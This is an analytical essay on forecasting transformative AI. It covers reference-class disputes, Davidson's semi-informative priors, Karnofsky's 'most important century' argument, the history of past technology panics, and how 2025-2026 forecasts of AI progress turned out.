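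The proposed precedents for transformative AI differ enormously from one another, and people disagree about whether AI forecasts tend to be too bold or too cautious.

### Which class does AI belong to?

Yudkowsky (2005), arguing with Hanson on a public mailing list, maintained in *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts* that no past situation was similar enough to give an outside view of when AI would arrive. Hanson suggested a reference class for such cases, made up of events that someone predicted while saying that nothing else was like them. Researchers could then count how many of these events happened and how long they took.

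This idea is ingenious because calling AI unprecedented would be enough to put it in the class. But Yudkowsky objected that Hanson already had a good idea of what he would find there. Hanson could instead have chosen all predictions about technology, or all predictions by people whose names end in N. Nobody could look up the members of his class, so a researcher would have to decide which predictions to include. Szilárd's expectation of an atomic bomb might count as a success, and every prophecy of the end of the world would count as a failure, so the success rate would depend largely on how many such prophecies the researcher collected.

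By 2010 there were at least three rival classes, which Yudkowsky compares in his essay:

| Who proposed it | Reference class | Past members | What it suggests about AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| taw, a LessWrong blogger | Beliefs in the coming of a new world, good or evil | Prophecies such as the apocalypse of Daniel | Nothing much will happen |
| Hanson | Jumps to a faster growth mode | Animal brains, humans, farming, industry | The whole economy will grow far faster |
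| Yudkowsky | Changes in how complex things come to exist | The origin of life, the start of human design | Things will not go on roughly as before |

Yudkowsky calls this "reference class tennis" and included his own class mainly to show how easy it is to play. He adds that one of the classes will look obvious afterwards, whatever happens. People will say that AI resembled the origin of life if it rapidly improves itself, and that the whole affair resembled the apocalypse of Daniel if nothing happens.

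Commenters on his essay had a similar dispute about aliens. One thought the obvious outside view of contact with aliens was the record of earlier contacts. Another asked why we shouldn't extrapolate a trend towards more peaceful contact as technology improves, and conclude that aliens would be extremely peaceful.

taw's class has a further problem. He put its success rate at 0%, but a run of failures doesn't show that success is impossible. It also covers only changes that people believed in beforehand. Farming and industry did create new worlds, but they don't count as successes if nobody predicted them.

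### Causes instead of classes

Yudkowsky mainly objects to using the outside view to end an argument. Hanson had warned that people usually make excuses for why their own case is exceptional, and that we should be wary of these excuses. Yudkowsky asks how we know that it is time to stop listening. The experiments show that students would have done better to look at their past deadlines and ignore their plans. That tells us very little about whether someone who has looked at the history of economic growth should ignore arguments about how AI works.

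He would rather reason about causes and accept that this gives only weak, vague predictions. For example, he predicted that some AI would eventually improve itself rapidly, rather than the whole world economy speeding up together. He thinks such a prediction is much less risky than a student's promise to finish ten days early.

Hanson replied in the comments that he had never tried to end the discussion and had spent a lot of time on Yudkowsky's arguments. He sees inside and outside views as a continuum. Outside views use categories based on visible features that have proved useful in many settings, while inside views refer to a thing's inner workings and need longer chains of inference. He asked Yudkowsky to say what the terms "intelligence" and "self-improving" leave out, and how well other people had done when they relied on them. According to another commenter's summary, Hanson's objection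 was that Yudkowsky's causal analysis used "poorly-grounded abstractions".

Yudkowsky is right that the experiments don't transfer to AI, but this doesn't show that causal reasoning works any better. Long chains of inference are unreliable. If an argument has five steps and each is 80% likely given the ones before it, the chance that they are all true is 33%. Yudkowsky avoids some of this problem by predicting very little, but a prediction that something will happen "eventually" is not much help to a government that has to decide what to do this decade.

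Hanson's questions are easier to answer now than they were in 2010, when no AI did much to improve itself. Anthropic now measures how much of its research AI does, and economists estimate the returns to such research. People can argue about these figures instead of whether AI is more like farming or the origin of life, though the figures don't settle whether an intelligence explosion will happen.

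Armstrong (2017) argues in *The Outside View isn't magic* that disputes over reference classes end once people have a good causal model. His example is Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. If a ministry rewards schools for higher test scores, schools will find ways to raise scores without teaching children more. If we know why the law holds, we can also tell when it won't apply. A central bank can safely use national output to set interest rates, because no shoe factory would falsify its sales to change the national figure.

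Armstrong doubts Hanson's growth modes for a similar reason. There are so few that the pattern may be a coincidence, and he thinks each transition has its own local explanation. A commenter disagrees, suggesting that several transitions may have happened because innovations began to spread in new ways. If so, Hanson's class would have a causal basis, and we could ask whether AI changes how innovations spread.

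### A prior based on almost no information

A forecaster could begin with how long people have been trying to build such an AI without success, instead of choosing between these classes. *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021) develops this approach for AGI that costs no more than a human doing the same work. A prior is the probability we give to something before considering the detailed evidence. Davidson's is "semi-informative" because it uses a little information about how difficult such projects usually are.

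The method comes from a problem that the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace posed. Suppose you know nothing about the universe except that the sun has risen on each of the last *N* days. Laplace assumed that it has the same unknown chance of rising every day, and that every possible value of that chance is equally likely at first. The probability of a sunrise tomorrow is then (*N* + 1)/(*N* + 2). After three sunrises this is 80%. It gets closer to 100% with every sunrise but never reaches it.

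For AGI, each calendar year of research is a "trial" with the same unknown chance of success, as Epoch AI's *Grokking Semi-informative priors* explains. Let 1/*F* be the chance that we would have given to the first year. After *n* years of failure, the chance of success in the next year is 1/(*n* + *F*), in the version of the model that Davidson mostly uses. The chance of success within the next *m* years is

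*m* / (*n* + *m* + *F* − 1).

The field of AI research began in 1956, so there had been about 65 years of failure by the end of 2020. Laplace's rule makes success and failure equally likely at first, so *F* is 2. The chance of failing for another 15 years is then 66/67 × 67/68 × … × 80/81, which simplifies to 66/81, so the chance of success is 15/81, or about 18.5%.

This is too high because the starting assumption is absurd, implying that in 1956 there was a 50% chance of AGI within a year and a 91% chance within ten years. The answer also depends on how we divide up time. If each trial is a month instead of a year, the chance of AGI in the first ten years becomes 99%. Davidson avoids both problems by first deciding how likely success should be over some period, such as 20 years, and then choosing *F* to match.

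The choice of *F* makes a large difference:

| Chance in the first year | Chance in the next year, after 65 failures | Chance within the next 15 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1/67 | 18.5% |
| 1/50 | 1/115 | 11.6% |
| 1/100 | 1/165 | 8.4% |
| 1/300 | 1/365 | 4.0% |
| 1/1,000 | 1/1,065 | 1.4% |

The 65 years of failure to build AGI are strong evidence against extreme early optimism, but they should barely change the forecast of someone who expected a long wait. With *F* at 300, the chance of AGI in the first 15 years was 4.8%, and after 65 years of failure the chance for the next 15 is still 4.0%. Decades of failed attempts are therefore a weak reason to think AGI is far away, unless one initially expected it to be easy.

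### How Davidson chose his numbers

The reference class problem returns when we have to choose *F*. Davidson used four classes:

- **Ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build.** He lists 11 successes, with a median time of 75 years. After allowing for the failures that such a list leaves out, he suggests about 1/300.
- **Technologies that scientific fields were trying to build in 2020.** If he gave all of them a high chance, he would have to expect an implausible number of transformative technologies within ten years. This suggests a limit of about 1/100.
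- **Technologies that transformed work and society.** If there have been only two of these, the chance should be below about 1/130.
- **Notable mathematical conjectures.** About one in 170 unsolved conjectures is solved each year. This class has the best data, but he considers it the least relevant.

He calls all four arguments "fairly weak". His central estimate is 1/300, and he thinks someone else could reasonably differ by a factor of three or more.

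He also tried defining a trial as a given percentage increase in the total work done by AI researchers, or in the computing power used to train the largest models. Both were growing quickly, so these definitions gave many more trials over the next 15 years than counting calendar years did. His central estimate for AGI by 2036 was 4% using calendar years, 8% using researchers' work and 15% using computing power. Combining these, and allowing a 10% chance that AGI is impossible, he estimated an 8% chance of AGI by 2036, with a plausible range of 1 to 18%, and a 20% chance by 2100.

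Hájek and Hanson both reviewed the report. A harsher critic, commenting on LessWrong's copy of *Grokking Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, argued that it makes no sense to speak of a "first trial" at building AGI, let alone to give it a probability. Treating research as a lottery with a draw every year is certainly artificial. Davidson replies to such objections by comparing his model with models in which researchers must complete several steps in order. Those models gave much lower probabilities at first, but after a few decades their results were within a factor of two of his.

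### What has happened since 2021

Nobody can say yet whether Davidson's 8% was a good estimate of the chance of AGI by 2036, because that is ten years away. But the evidence about AGI has changed a great deal. Mollick already calls Claude Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI, and the AI Futures Project now expects AGI much sooner than it did.

The formula's estimate, meanwhile, has moved the other way. By the end of 2026 there will have been 71 years of failure, with nine years left in the same period. If *F* is 300, the chance of success within the period falls from 4.0% to 2.4%. Someone who had considered only the passage of time since 2021 would now be more confident that AGI won't arrive before the period ends.

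Davidson deliberately left out evidence about how close researchers were to AGI and expected people to add it, so the omission isn't an error in his reasoning. In 2021 he thought it made his near-term probabilities too high, since the best AI systems were nowhere near AGI, but now it makes them too low.

### When a forecast sounds too wild

Many people reject forecasts of transformative AI as too wild before considering a model like Davidson's. Karnofsky had this reaction himself and tried to turn it into an argument. He thinks that when a claim sounds too wild, there is usually a simple, relevant way of looking at it that makes it seem very unlikely. For example, if a founder says that her company will be the next Google, we might reply that there are perhaps millions of start-ups and almost none become anything like Google. This gives her claim a low prior, and she has to explain why her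 company is different.

Karnofsky had claimed a 15 to 30% chance that this is the most important century in history, in one sense or another. A sceptic could reply as follows:

1. Humans have existed for between 500 and 50,000 centuries, depending on who counts as human.
2. If our future is as long as our past, there will be between 1,000 and 100,000 centuries in total.
3. Only one of them can be the most important, so the prior for this one is between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000.

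If civilisation lasts for billions of years, as Karnofsky thinks it might, the prior falls below 1 in 10 million.

Karnofsky answers that if civilisation lasts that long, we are living at its beginning, when important choices are more likely. People took only about 10,000 years to get from early civilisation to computers and space travel. He thinks we can reasonably expect to launch a galaxy-spanning civilisation eventually, probably within the next 1,000 centuries. This gives an average century about a 1 in 1,000 chance of being the one when it happens.

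He admits that this is still about 100 times too low for his claim. To get from 1 in 1,000 to 15%, he would need evidence that is about 180 times as likely if this is the most important century as if it isn't. To reach 30%, the evidence would need to be about 430 times as likely.

Ordinary evidence can be strong enough to justify believing something very improbable. A newspaper report can convince us that a particular lottery ticket won, although the odds against it were millions to one, because newspapers rarely print the wrong number. Karnofsky points out that this century is unusual in ways we can already see. The world economy has grown more in the last two centuries than in all the time before, and AI research is less than a century old.

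The sceptic's argument treats all centuries as alike, which is another choice of reference class. We could instead compare this century only with others that have had computers, and there is just one. That class is far too small to give a probability, but using all centuries leaves out most of what we know about this one.

Forecasting the arrival of AI itself requires much weaker evidence if we start from a prior like Davidson's. That prior gave AGI a 13% chance of arriving by 2060 and a 20% chance by 2100. In 2021 Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI at about 50% by 2060 and two-thirds by 2100. Evidence seven or eight times as likely if AI arrives by those dates as if it doesn't would be enough to raise Davidson's figures to Karnofsky's. Karnofsky needs stronger evidence for his "most important century" claim because it is also about what AI would do after it arrived.

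### One number or a range?

Davidson's 8% sounds more definite than it is, since he found anything from 1 to 18% plausible. Some people would give only the range. Such a range is called an imprecise probability, meaning a set of probabilities that the evidence does not rule out. If you have tossed a coin thousands of times and half the tosses were heads, you can say the chance of heads is 50%. You might also say 50% for a bent coin you have never tossed, but "somewhere between 20 and 80%" would tell people how little you know.

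A range has problems of its own:

- **Its ends are as hard to justify as a single number.** There is no obvious reason why Davidson's range should stop at 18% and not at 15 or 25%.
- **Learning more can make it wider.** Suppose we find evidence ten times as likely if AGI will arrive by 2036 as if it won't. Then 1% becomes about 9%, and 18% becomes about 69%.
- **A very cautious range may never move.** If we allow the first-year chance to be as small as we like, the bottom of the range is effectively zero, and no finite amount of evidence will raise it.

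A range is still more honest when the evidence doesn't favour one number within it. It can also be enough for a decision. If a government thinks a cheap emergency plan is worthwhile at even a 0.5% chance of AGI by 2036, it doesn't matter whether the true figure is 1% or 18%. But if an expensive measure is worthwhile only above 10%, the government has to take some view of where in the range the probability lies, or use a decision rule that doesn't require one.

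### Should governments use these numbers?

Narayanan and Kapoor think governments should not base policy on estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction. In a 2024 essay that they still list as foundational, they argue that there are only three ways to justify a probability to a sceptic, and that all three fail in this case.

People have compared extinction from AI to animal extinctions, the Industrial Revolution and accidents that killed many people. None of these shows whether anyone will build a superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

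Scientists can estimate the chance of a catastrophic asteroid impact, even though nobody has recorded one, because they have observed thousands of small impacts, know how the frequency of impacts changes with size, and can calculate how much damage a large one would do. There is no similar theory of AI from which to estimate probabilities.

In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median AI expert judged the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 to be 3%, while the median expert forecaster put it at 0.38%. A quarter of the AI experts said 12% or more, and another quarter said 0.25% or less. The participants spent months trying to persuade one another, but few changed their minds.

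We also can't find out whom to trust by looking at past forecasts. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, but one of them never gives a probability below 1%. That forecaster would greatly exaggerate the chance of a one-in-a-million disaster. Yet with one common scoring method, it would take around 100 million forecasts to tell reliably which of the two was better.

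They also argue on political grounds that a liberal government should not restrict people's freedom over controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, so it must be able to explain its reasons. Numbers don't necessarily help it do so. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist because she put the chance of AI doom at only 15%, which bewildered experts.

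Narayanan and Kapoor agree with Yudkowsky that AI has no proper reference class, although he is far more worried about AI than they are. They do use electricity as a precedent, but for the separate question of how quickly firms will adopt AI.

Hickman (2024), in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, replies that people will make claims about the future whether or not they use numbers, and that phrases like "very unlikely" mean different things to different people. She thinks numbers also show how people would change their minds. In her example, you put the risk from AI at one in a million and she puts it at 10%. Then AI helps someone carry out a cyberattack that shuts down the US power grid for a day. You had given such an attack a 1% chance, so you raise your estimate to one in a thousand. She had given it an 80% chance, so she raises hers only to 10.2%.

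Your numbers in this example contradict each other. A 1% chance of an attack, followed by a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe, is already a risk of one in 100,000, ten times your original estimate. The mistake supports Hickman's case, because nobody could have found it if you had said that the risk was "negligible" and then "small".

Narayanan and Kapoor do not want governments to ignore the risk. They recommend policies that make sense across a range of estimates and would help even if the risk were negligible. But they predict that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk. One objection is that if nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to be confident about what would increase it, and that a good policy should also work if the risk turns out to be high.

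Another reader objects that even a well-supported probability of AI disaster may depend on how governments respond to it. We can estimate the chance of an asteroid impact assuming nobody tries to prevent it, and then decide whether to try. AI has no such baseline, because people build it, and companies try to make it controllable as part of making it useful. A forecaster who gives a low probability of disaster may be assuming that governments will step in. If a government does nothing because the probability is low, that assumption becomes false.

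## What is the record of judging new technologies by old ones?

There are no past cases of transformative AI to check a probability against. But people have judged new technologies by older ones for centuries, and we can check how accurate those judgments were. People often draw two opposite lessons from this history. One is that people always fear new technologies and the fears turn out to be silly. The other is that enthusiasts always promise revolutions and most of them never happen. Someone who believes both would see no reason to worry about AI.

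### A list of false alarms

Dossier's *The AI Moral Panic Will Pass, Just Like All The Other Ones* lists nine technologies that people once feared: writing, the printing press, the bicycle, the telegraph, the Kodak camera, radio, television, video games and the internet. Plato has Socrates worry that writing will ruin people's memories. In the 1890s people warned that cycling would give riders a disfiguring "bicycle face". All nine are now part of ordinary life. The article says that AI could be different but probably won't be.

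Schlott (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Is Scary*, draws the same lesson for the Cato Institute. Others apply it to jobs. CSIS's *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom* traces the fear that machines will destroy jobs to the Luddites, who broke textile machinery in the early nineteenth century, and argues that this fear has always proved wrong. City Journal's *Why We Shouldn't Panic About AI* gives the panic over factory robots in the 1960s as another example.

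Comparisons with old technologies often lead to conclusions about regulation. Grady and Castro (2023), in *Tech Panics, Generative AI, and the Need for Regulatory Caution*, advised governments to hold off on new laws aimed at generative AI until the hysteria had died down. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argued that our response to technology is a larger danger than the technology itself, because in making hasty rules we may sacrifice durable laws that apply to everyone.

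These writers have a point, since panic about AI tells us little if people panic about almost everything new. But even after nine false alarms, Laplace's rule puts the chance of another good outcome at 10/11, or about 91%, which leaves about a 9% chance of a bad one. That risk might be acceptable for a bicycle, but not for a technology that could do irreversible harm to everyone.

### Fears that proved right

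The list is not a fair sample either. Dossier took its examples from Techlashed, a timeline of moral panics by Andrew Maynard of Arizona State University. People usually call a fear a panic because they think it was exaggerated, so a timeline of panics will leave out most fears that were justified.

Leaded petrol is a well-documented case. In the 1920s the oil industry began adding lead to petrol to stop engines knocking, and the exhaust polluted air and soil. The American Historical Association (2026) recounts this in introducing an article on what the history of leaded petrol should make us ask about AI. In October 1924, lead poisoning killed five workers at a Standard Oil refinery in New Jersey that was making the additive. People had warned of the danger from the start, including the Yale physiologist Yandell Henderson, who predicted that car exhaust would slowly poison the public too.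 In 1926 an official committee found no good grounds for a ban. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped in 2021.

Fears about jobs also have a mixed record. The Luddites were wrong about employment as a whole but largely right about their own trades. Dossier points out that the number of bank tellers rose for decades after cash machines arrived, but in the United States it has been falling since about 2010, as customers have moved to online banking.

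### Harms that fear prevented

A fear can look unfounded afterwards because people acted on it. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons, the gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, would deplete the ozone layer. In 1987 governments agreed to cut production, and they later banned most of it. The ozone layer is now recovering, so someone who looked only at the outcome might count the warning as a false alarm.

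Even the Kodak camera, which is on Dossier's list, belongs partly in this group. In 1890 the lawyers Samuel Warren and Louis Brandeis cited "instantaneous photographs" in arguing for a legal right to privacy. In 1903 New York made it illegal for advertisers to use someone's picture without consent. Laws also made trains safer. After a collision near Armagh killed 80 people in 1889, Parliament required railways to fit passenger trains with better brakes.

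The millennium bug is harder to judge. Governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars fixing software that might have failed on 1 January 2000, and very little went wrong. Places that had spent much less also had few problems, which suggests that some of the money was wasted. But those places may have benefited from repairs that others had paid for.

The record is a poor argument for waiting to regulate, since some of the good outcomes in it came from regulation. Brookings' *History's message about regulating AI* draws the more defensible lesson that, because most inventions had both good and bad results, governments should address a technology's effects rather than broad fears of the technology.

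### Disasters that would end the record

A catastrophe that killed everyone could not appear in anyone's history. Imagine a thousand civilisations that each adopt nine technologies, each with a 10% chance of destroying the civilisation. About 387 would survive all nine, and historians in each could say that every past warning of destruction had been a false alarm.

Philosophers disagree about what those historians could learn from having survived. On one view, survival is evidence of safety, though not strong evidence, because it is only about 2.6 times as likely if the technologies were harmless as if each carried a 10% risk. On another view, it is no evidence at all, because nobody could have observed any other outcome.

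We can look back only on technologies that humanity survived. This hardly matters for television, which nobody expected to cause human extinction, but it matters for nuclear weapons, because nobody would be left to cite the arms race if it had ended badly enough. The historian Adam Tooze notices that people who look to history for guidance usually find something comforting, such as that the superpowers managed the nuclear arms race. In *Against historic normalization*, Tooze (2026) asks whether we would invoke such comparisons so lightly if they had "truly nightmarish conclusions".

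Near misses stay in the record, so they are better evidence about extreme risks than the absence of a disaster. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported American missiles that did not exist. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly judged it a false alarm. The arms race could therefore have been very dangerous even though the world survived it.

A government may have to act without knowing how large a technology's risk is. In *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, Tokson (2024) imagines scientists telling the head of a US agency that a new technology could do enormous harm to the public, but that they can't quantify the risk with any precision. Tokson thinks policymakers should address AI's future risks now, even though those risks are uncertain. The agency head would learn more by asking the scientists for their reasons than by studying past scares about new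 technologies, such as "bicycle face".

### Promised revolutions that fizzled

AI's own early years are a standard example of a revolution that failed to arrive. The field got its name from a 1956 summer meeting at Dartmouth College. According to the American Historical Association's *Historical Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (2024), elite scientists with military connections marketed AI to the government. They were not modest about it:

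- The proposal for the meeting suggested that ten scientists could make a significant advance in one summer.
- In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would discover and prove an important new theorem.
- In 1965 Simon gave machines twenty years to become capable of any work a man can do.

In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill reported to the British research council that no part of AI research had had the major impact its supporters had promised. Britain then withdrew most of its funding for the field.

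Simon and Newell were right about what computers would eventually do but wrong about when. A computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, about thirty years later than they had predicted. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) reports that AI had solved hundreds of important open problems in mathematics by October 2026. Whether a promised revolution has failed depends on when we judge it. Amara's law, the saying that we overestimate a technology's effects in the short run and underestimate them in the long run, fits this history well, but it would fit almost any history because it doesn't specify when the long run begins.

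People who list technologies that fell short of their promises tend to leave out the ones that were wrongly dismissed. In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, said that anyone who hoped to get power from transforming atoms was talking "moonshine". Leo Szilárd read about the speech in *The Times* and soon thought of the nuclear chain reaction. In December 1942 Enrico Fermi's team started the first nuclear reactor.

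Rutherford had a good reason for what he said. Physicists were then splitting atoms by firing particles at them, and because nearly all the particles missed, the process used far more energy than it released. He was right about the methods he knew, but he hadn't conceived of the chain reaction. Lighthill was in much the same position in 1973, when he argued that AI programs failed on realistic problems because the number of possibilities to search grew explosively. This was a fair criticism of those programs, but most of today's AI works differently.

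### Fitting curves to history

Some people fit a curve to the whole of history and extend it, rather than choosing examples. In 1904 the historian Henry Adams noticed that coal output kept doubling and proposed a "Law of Acceleration", which he later extended to thought. He expected progress to resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest (Fisher and Severini, 2025, *Making AI Inevitable*).

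Adams got his dates from a 1909 essay, in which he supposed that the length of each phase of history, in years, is the square root of the length of the one before. If the mechanical phase lasted 300 years, from 1600 to 1900, the next phase would last about 17 years and the one after it about four, so thought would reach its limit in 1921. If it lasted until 2000, the later phases would last 20 years and about four and a half, and the limit would come around 2025.

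Adams's formula is meaningless because its result depends on the unit of time, though the 2025 date may look prophetic because AI was improving quickly that year. The square root of 400 years is 20 years, but if the same period is counted as 4,800 months, the square root is about 69 months, or less than six years. If Adams had counted in months, the same method would have put the limit in 2006.

Theodore Modis, a leading critic of such predictions, prefers S-curves, which rise quickly and then level off. In 2005 he fitted one to internet adoption and expected it to stop at about 72% of people, though he called the forecast notional and not strictly scientific. Adoption in the United States is now about 92% and still rising.

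It is hard to see a ceiling coming because the early part of an S-curve looks almost exponential. Suppose one quantity starts at 1 and doubles every year, while another starts at 1 and follows an S-curve with a ceiling of 100:

| Year | Doubling every year | S-curve with a ceiling of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 8 | 7.5 |
| 5 | 32 | 24 |
| 7 | 128 | 56 |

Nobody could tell the two apart in year 3 if the measurements were slightly inaccurate. The inventor Ray Kurzweil accepts that each technology follows an S-curve, but he argues that new technologies keep taking over from old ones, so progress as a whole stays exponential. Modis thinks progress as a whole may also be an S-curve, with us near the middle. Kurzweil replies that they disagree only about how long the curves will take to level off, which nobody can yet determine from the data.

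### Are disputes about AI really disputes about history?

Fisher and Severini think disagreements about whether AI will transform society are mainly philosophical ones about how history and technology develop, rather than technical ones about AI. They call those who expect a transformation "transformationalists" and their opponents "skeptics". Strong transformationalists, such as Kurzweil, think a transformation is inevitable, while weak ones, such as the philosopher Nick Bostrom, think it is likely. Weak skeptics, such as Modis, also extend historical trends but expect less change. Strong skeptics, such as the philosopher Margaret Boden, doubt that long-range forecasts of technology are worth much.

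According to Fisher and Severini, everyone in the debate has to answer three questions that science cannot settle:

- Can intelligence exist outside biology, and would we recognise it?
- How far ahead can we make predictions about technology?
- Will innovation accelerate, stay steady or stagnate?

This describes Kurzweil and Modis very well, but it works less well for people who argue from how AI is built and used. *Why They Disagree* (2025) breaks arguments about AI risk into their premises, including the AI researcher Yann LeCun's case that the risks are manageable. His historical premise is that countermeasures have followed every technological breakthrough. He combines this with the claim that AI breakthroughs will spread quickly through the industry, so nobody will gain a lasting advantage. He also argues that people will have AI assistants that block manipulative AI the way a filter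 blocks spam. These claims about AI could be false whatever one believes about history. LeCun's argument is about safety, not whether AI will be transformative, so it tests the thesis only indirectly.

Fisher and Severini also understate how much evidence can help answer their own questions. Whether innovation accelerates depends largely on whether the returns to research are above 1. Economists are trying to measure those returns, but their data so far are weak. And because transformative AI is defined only by its effects, we may not need to know whether a machine is truly intelligent.

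Evidence about AI has changed people's minds, too. In Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), a forecaster writes that he doubted language models were the right tool for forecasting, partly because they seemed poor at producing new insights, until they began solving important open problems in mathematics. Evidence has also made people more cautious. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines* describes how many in the industry had hoped that training AI on mathematics and coding would make it better at messier tasks, and how their enthusiasm faded during 2025 when it mostly didn't.

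Fisher and Severini's thesis is therefore more plausible for forecasts of the distant future, where there is little evidence to argue about. They also point out that a company or government that thinks AGI is inevitable has a strong reason to race to build it first, which makes AGI more likely.

### How recent forecasts turned out

Forecasts with numbers and dates are a fairer test than lists of panics or failed promises, because people write them down before they know the outcome. In October 2026 Todd, who writes about AI, scored the previous 18 months of such forecasts. Almost everyone had expected AI to progress more slowly than it did. The general public and superforecasters (people with the best records at predicting world events) underestimated progress most, and AI experts underestimated it less. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. If they said something would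 happen in six months, it usually took six to 18 months.

Todd took part in some of these forecasts, as a member of a panel called LEAP, and was more optimistic about AI than most:

| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of programming | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
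| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time, as measured by METR | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Large effects on GDP or employment | Most forecasters: none by now | None so far |

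The largest miss was in mathematics. The median estimate in a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers was that AI would not solve a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems until about 2054. AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. Todd had given this only a 7% chance by the end of 2027. Eric Schmidt predicted it in July 2025, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy".

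An earlier tournament produced similar errors. In 2022 superforecasters gave AI about a 2% chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI experts gave it about 9%. In July 2025 systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal standard.

Experts have not always been too cautious. In 2016, 352 AI researchers estimated when AI would reach 32 milestones. About six years later, after the release of ChatGPT, Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* judged their forecasts "just right" overall. Geoffrey Hinton, who later won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, was too bold when he said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would soon read scans better than they could. He now admits he was wrong about the jobs, according to *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do* (Bolt, 2026).

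### Did base rates cause the misses?

Superforecasters did poorly on AI questions, but their habit of starting from base rates may not be the reason. The public did about as badly, and people left to themselves tend to neglect base rates. AI experts, who know far more about the causes at work, also expected slower progress than occurred.

AI forecasting systems rely on base rates even more than people do. *Telling the Future* considers this their main advantage, because they work fast enough to ground almost every part of a forecast in past frequencies. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a contest on a wide range of events, for the first time in September 2026, and other AIs came second and fifth. An analysis in July had found AI about level with superforecasters. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted,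 in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, that AI would not be meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections. These results do not yet prove that prediction wrong, but they make it look less likely to hold.

So base rates still work well for ordinary questions, but they may have hurt forecasts of AI because forecasters drew them from the wrong period. AI had been improving faster since 2024, but in early 2025 Todd couldn't tell whether this would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the old pace and the new one. Both paces were base rates, and forecasters who used only the newer one would have done better.

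Todd's other mistake was about scale. On many benchmarks, going from 2% to 4% is as big a step as going from 10% to 20%. Suppose a score rises from 2% to 4% in six months. Someone who expects another two points every six months will forecast 12% after two more years, while someone who expects the score to keep doubling will forecast 64%.

Superforecasters were also predicting further ahead than the range over which they had proved reliable. The Hindustan Times cites a 2015 study in which they predicted events 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters predicted events 60 days ahead. A forecast made in August 2025 about the end of 2026 covers almost 500 days.

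The evidence therefore doesn't show that base rates caused the misses. To find out, researchers could randomly assign some forecasters to start from older technologies and others from AI's recent trend, then compare their results.

The rows of Todd's table are also not separate tests, because when AI improves faster than expected, it beats forecasts about mathematics, programming and revenue at the same time. In such a period, the most optimistic people will look best whatever their methods. Company leaders can see models they haven't released, which probably helped them, but they also have reasons to exaggerate. If progress had stalled in 2025, their forecasts would look about as wrong as Simon's did in 1973.

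### From benchmarks to society

Nearly all the forecasts that people got wrong were about benchmarks or revenue. Forecasters did better on questions closer to everyday life. They underestimated AI's share of work tasks only modestly, and most correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now. The prediction about GDP and employment was easier, because national statistics rarely change much in 18 months.

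In *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology*, Hanania thinks those who predicted that AI would improve very quickly have clearly been right. To him, this makes the lack of disruption even more puzzling, and he asks where the growth and job losses are. Revenue is a closer measure of economic impact than test scores are, because it shows that people will pay for AI, but revenue of $100 billion a year is only about a third of 1% of the American economy.

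The benchmarks may also exaggerate what AI can do at work. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, points out that they favour tidy tasks that a computer can mark. He compares them with internal OpenAI data on the length of real tasks that AI completes 80% of the time. That length grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend or the original *AI 2027* scenario implied. But Todd reports that events have moved 70 to 90% as fast as in *AI 2027*, which makes it one of the more accurate forecasts. Both can be right, because Todd's figure covers overall progress and Naam's data cover one kind of work.

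The misses should still affect forecasts about society, but only the part that depends on what AI can do. Suppose that in 2024 you expected AI to be able to diagnose most illnesses by 2040, and hospitals to take another 15 years to reorganise around it. If AI can do this in 2027 instead, your forecast for the hospitals should move from 2055 to 2042. To move it any earlier, you would need a reason to think hospitals will also change faster than you expected.

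## What can take the place of a close precedent?

In October 2026 Brianna Rosen, who directs the Oxford Programme for Cyber Technology Policy, told journalists that past technological revolutions are poor guides to the speed and scale of AI. A reporter who heard her concluded in Cybernews' *We think we've seen tech revolutions before* that comparisons with the printing press or the Industrial Revolution give us a false sense of security, because we feel we already know how to deal with another big change.

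Calling AI unprecedented and then ignoring what people already know can be just as dangerous. Rosen said that American forces had recently been ready to board a ship, which could have led to a clash with China, before they realised that an AI had made up the intelligence behind the plan. The AI was new, but armed forces have dealt with false alarms for decades. The United States, for example, tries to confirm a missile attack with a second, independent kind of sensor. A similar rule for intelligence reports would help whether the mistake came from an AI or a person.

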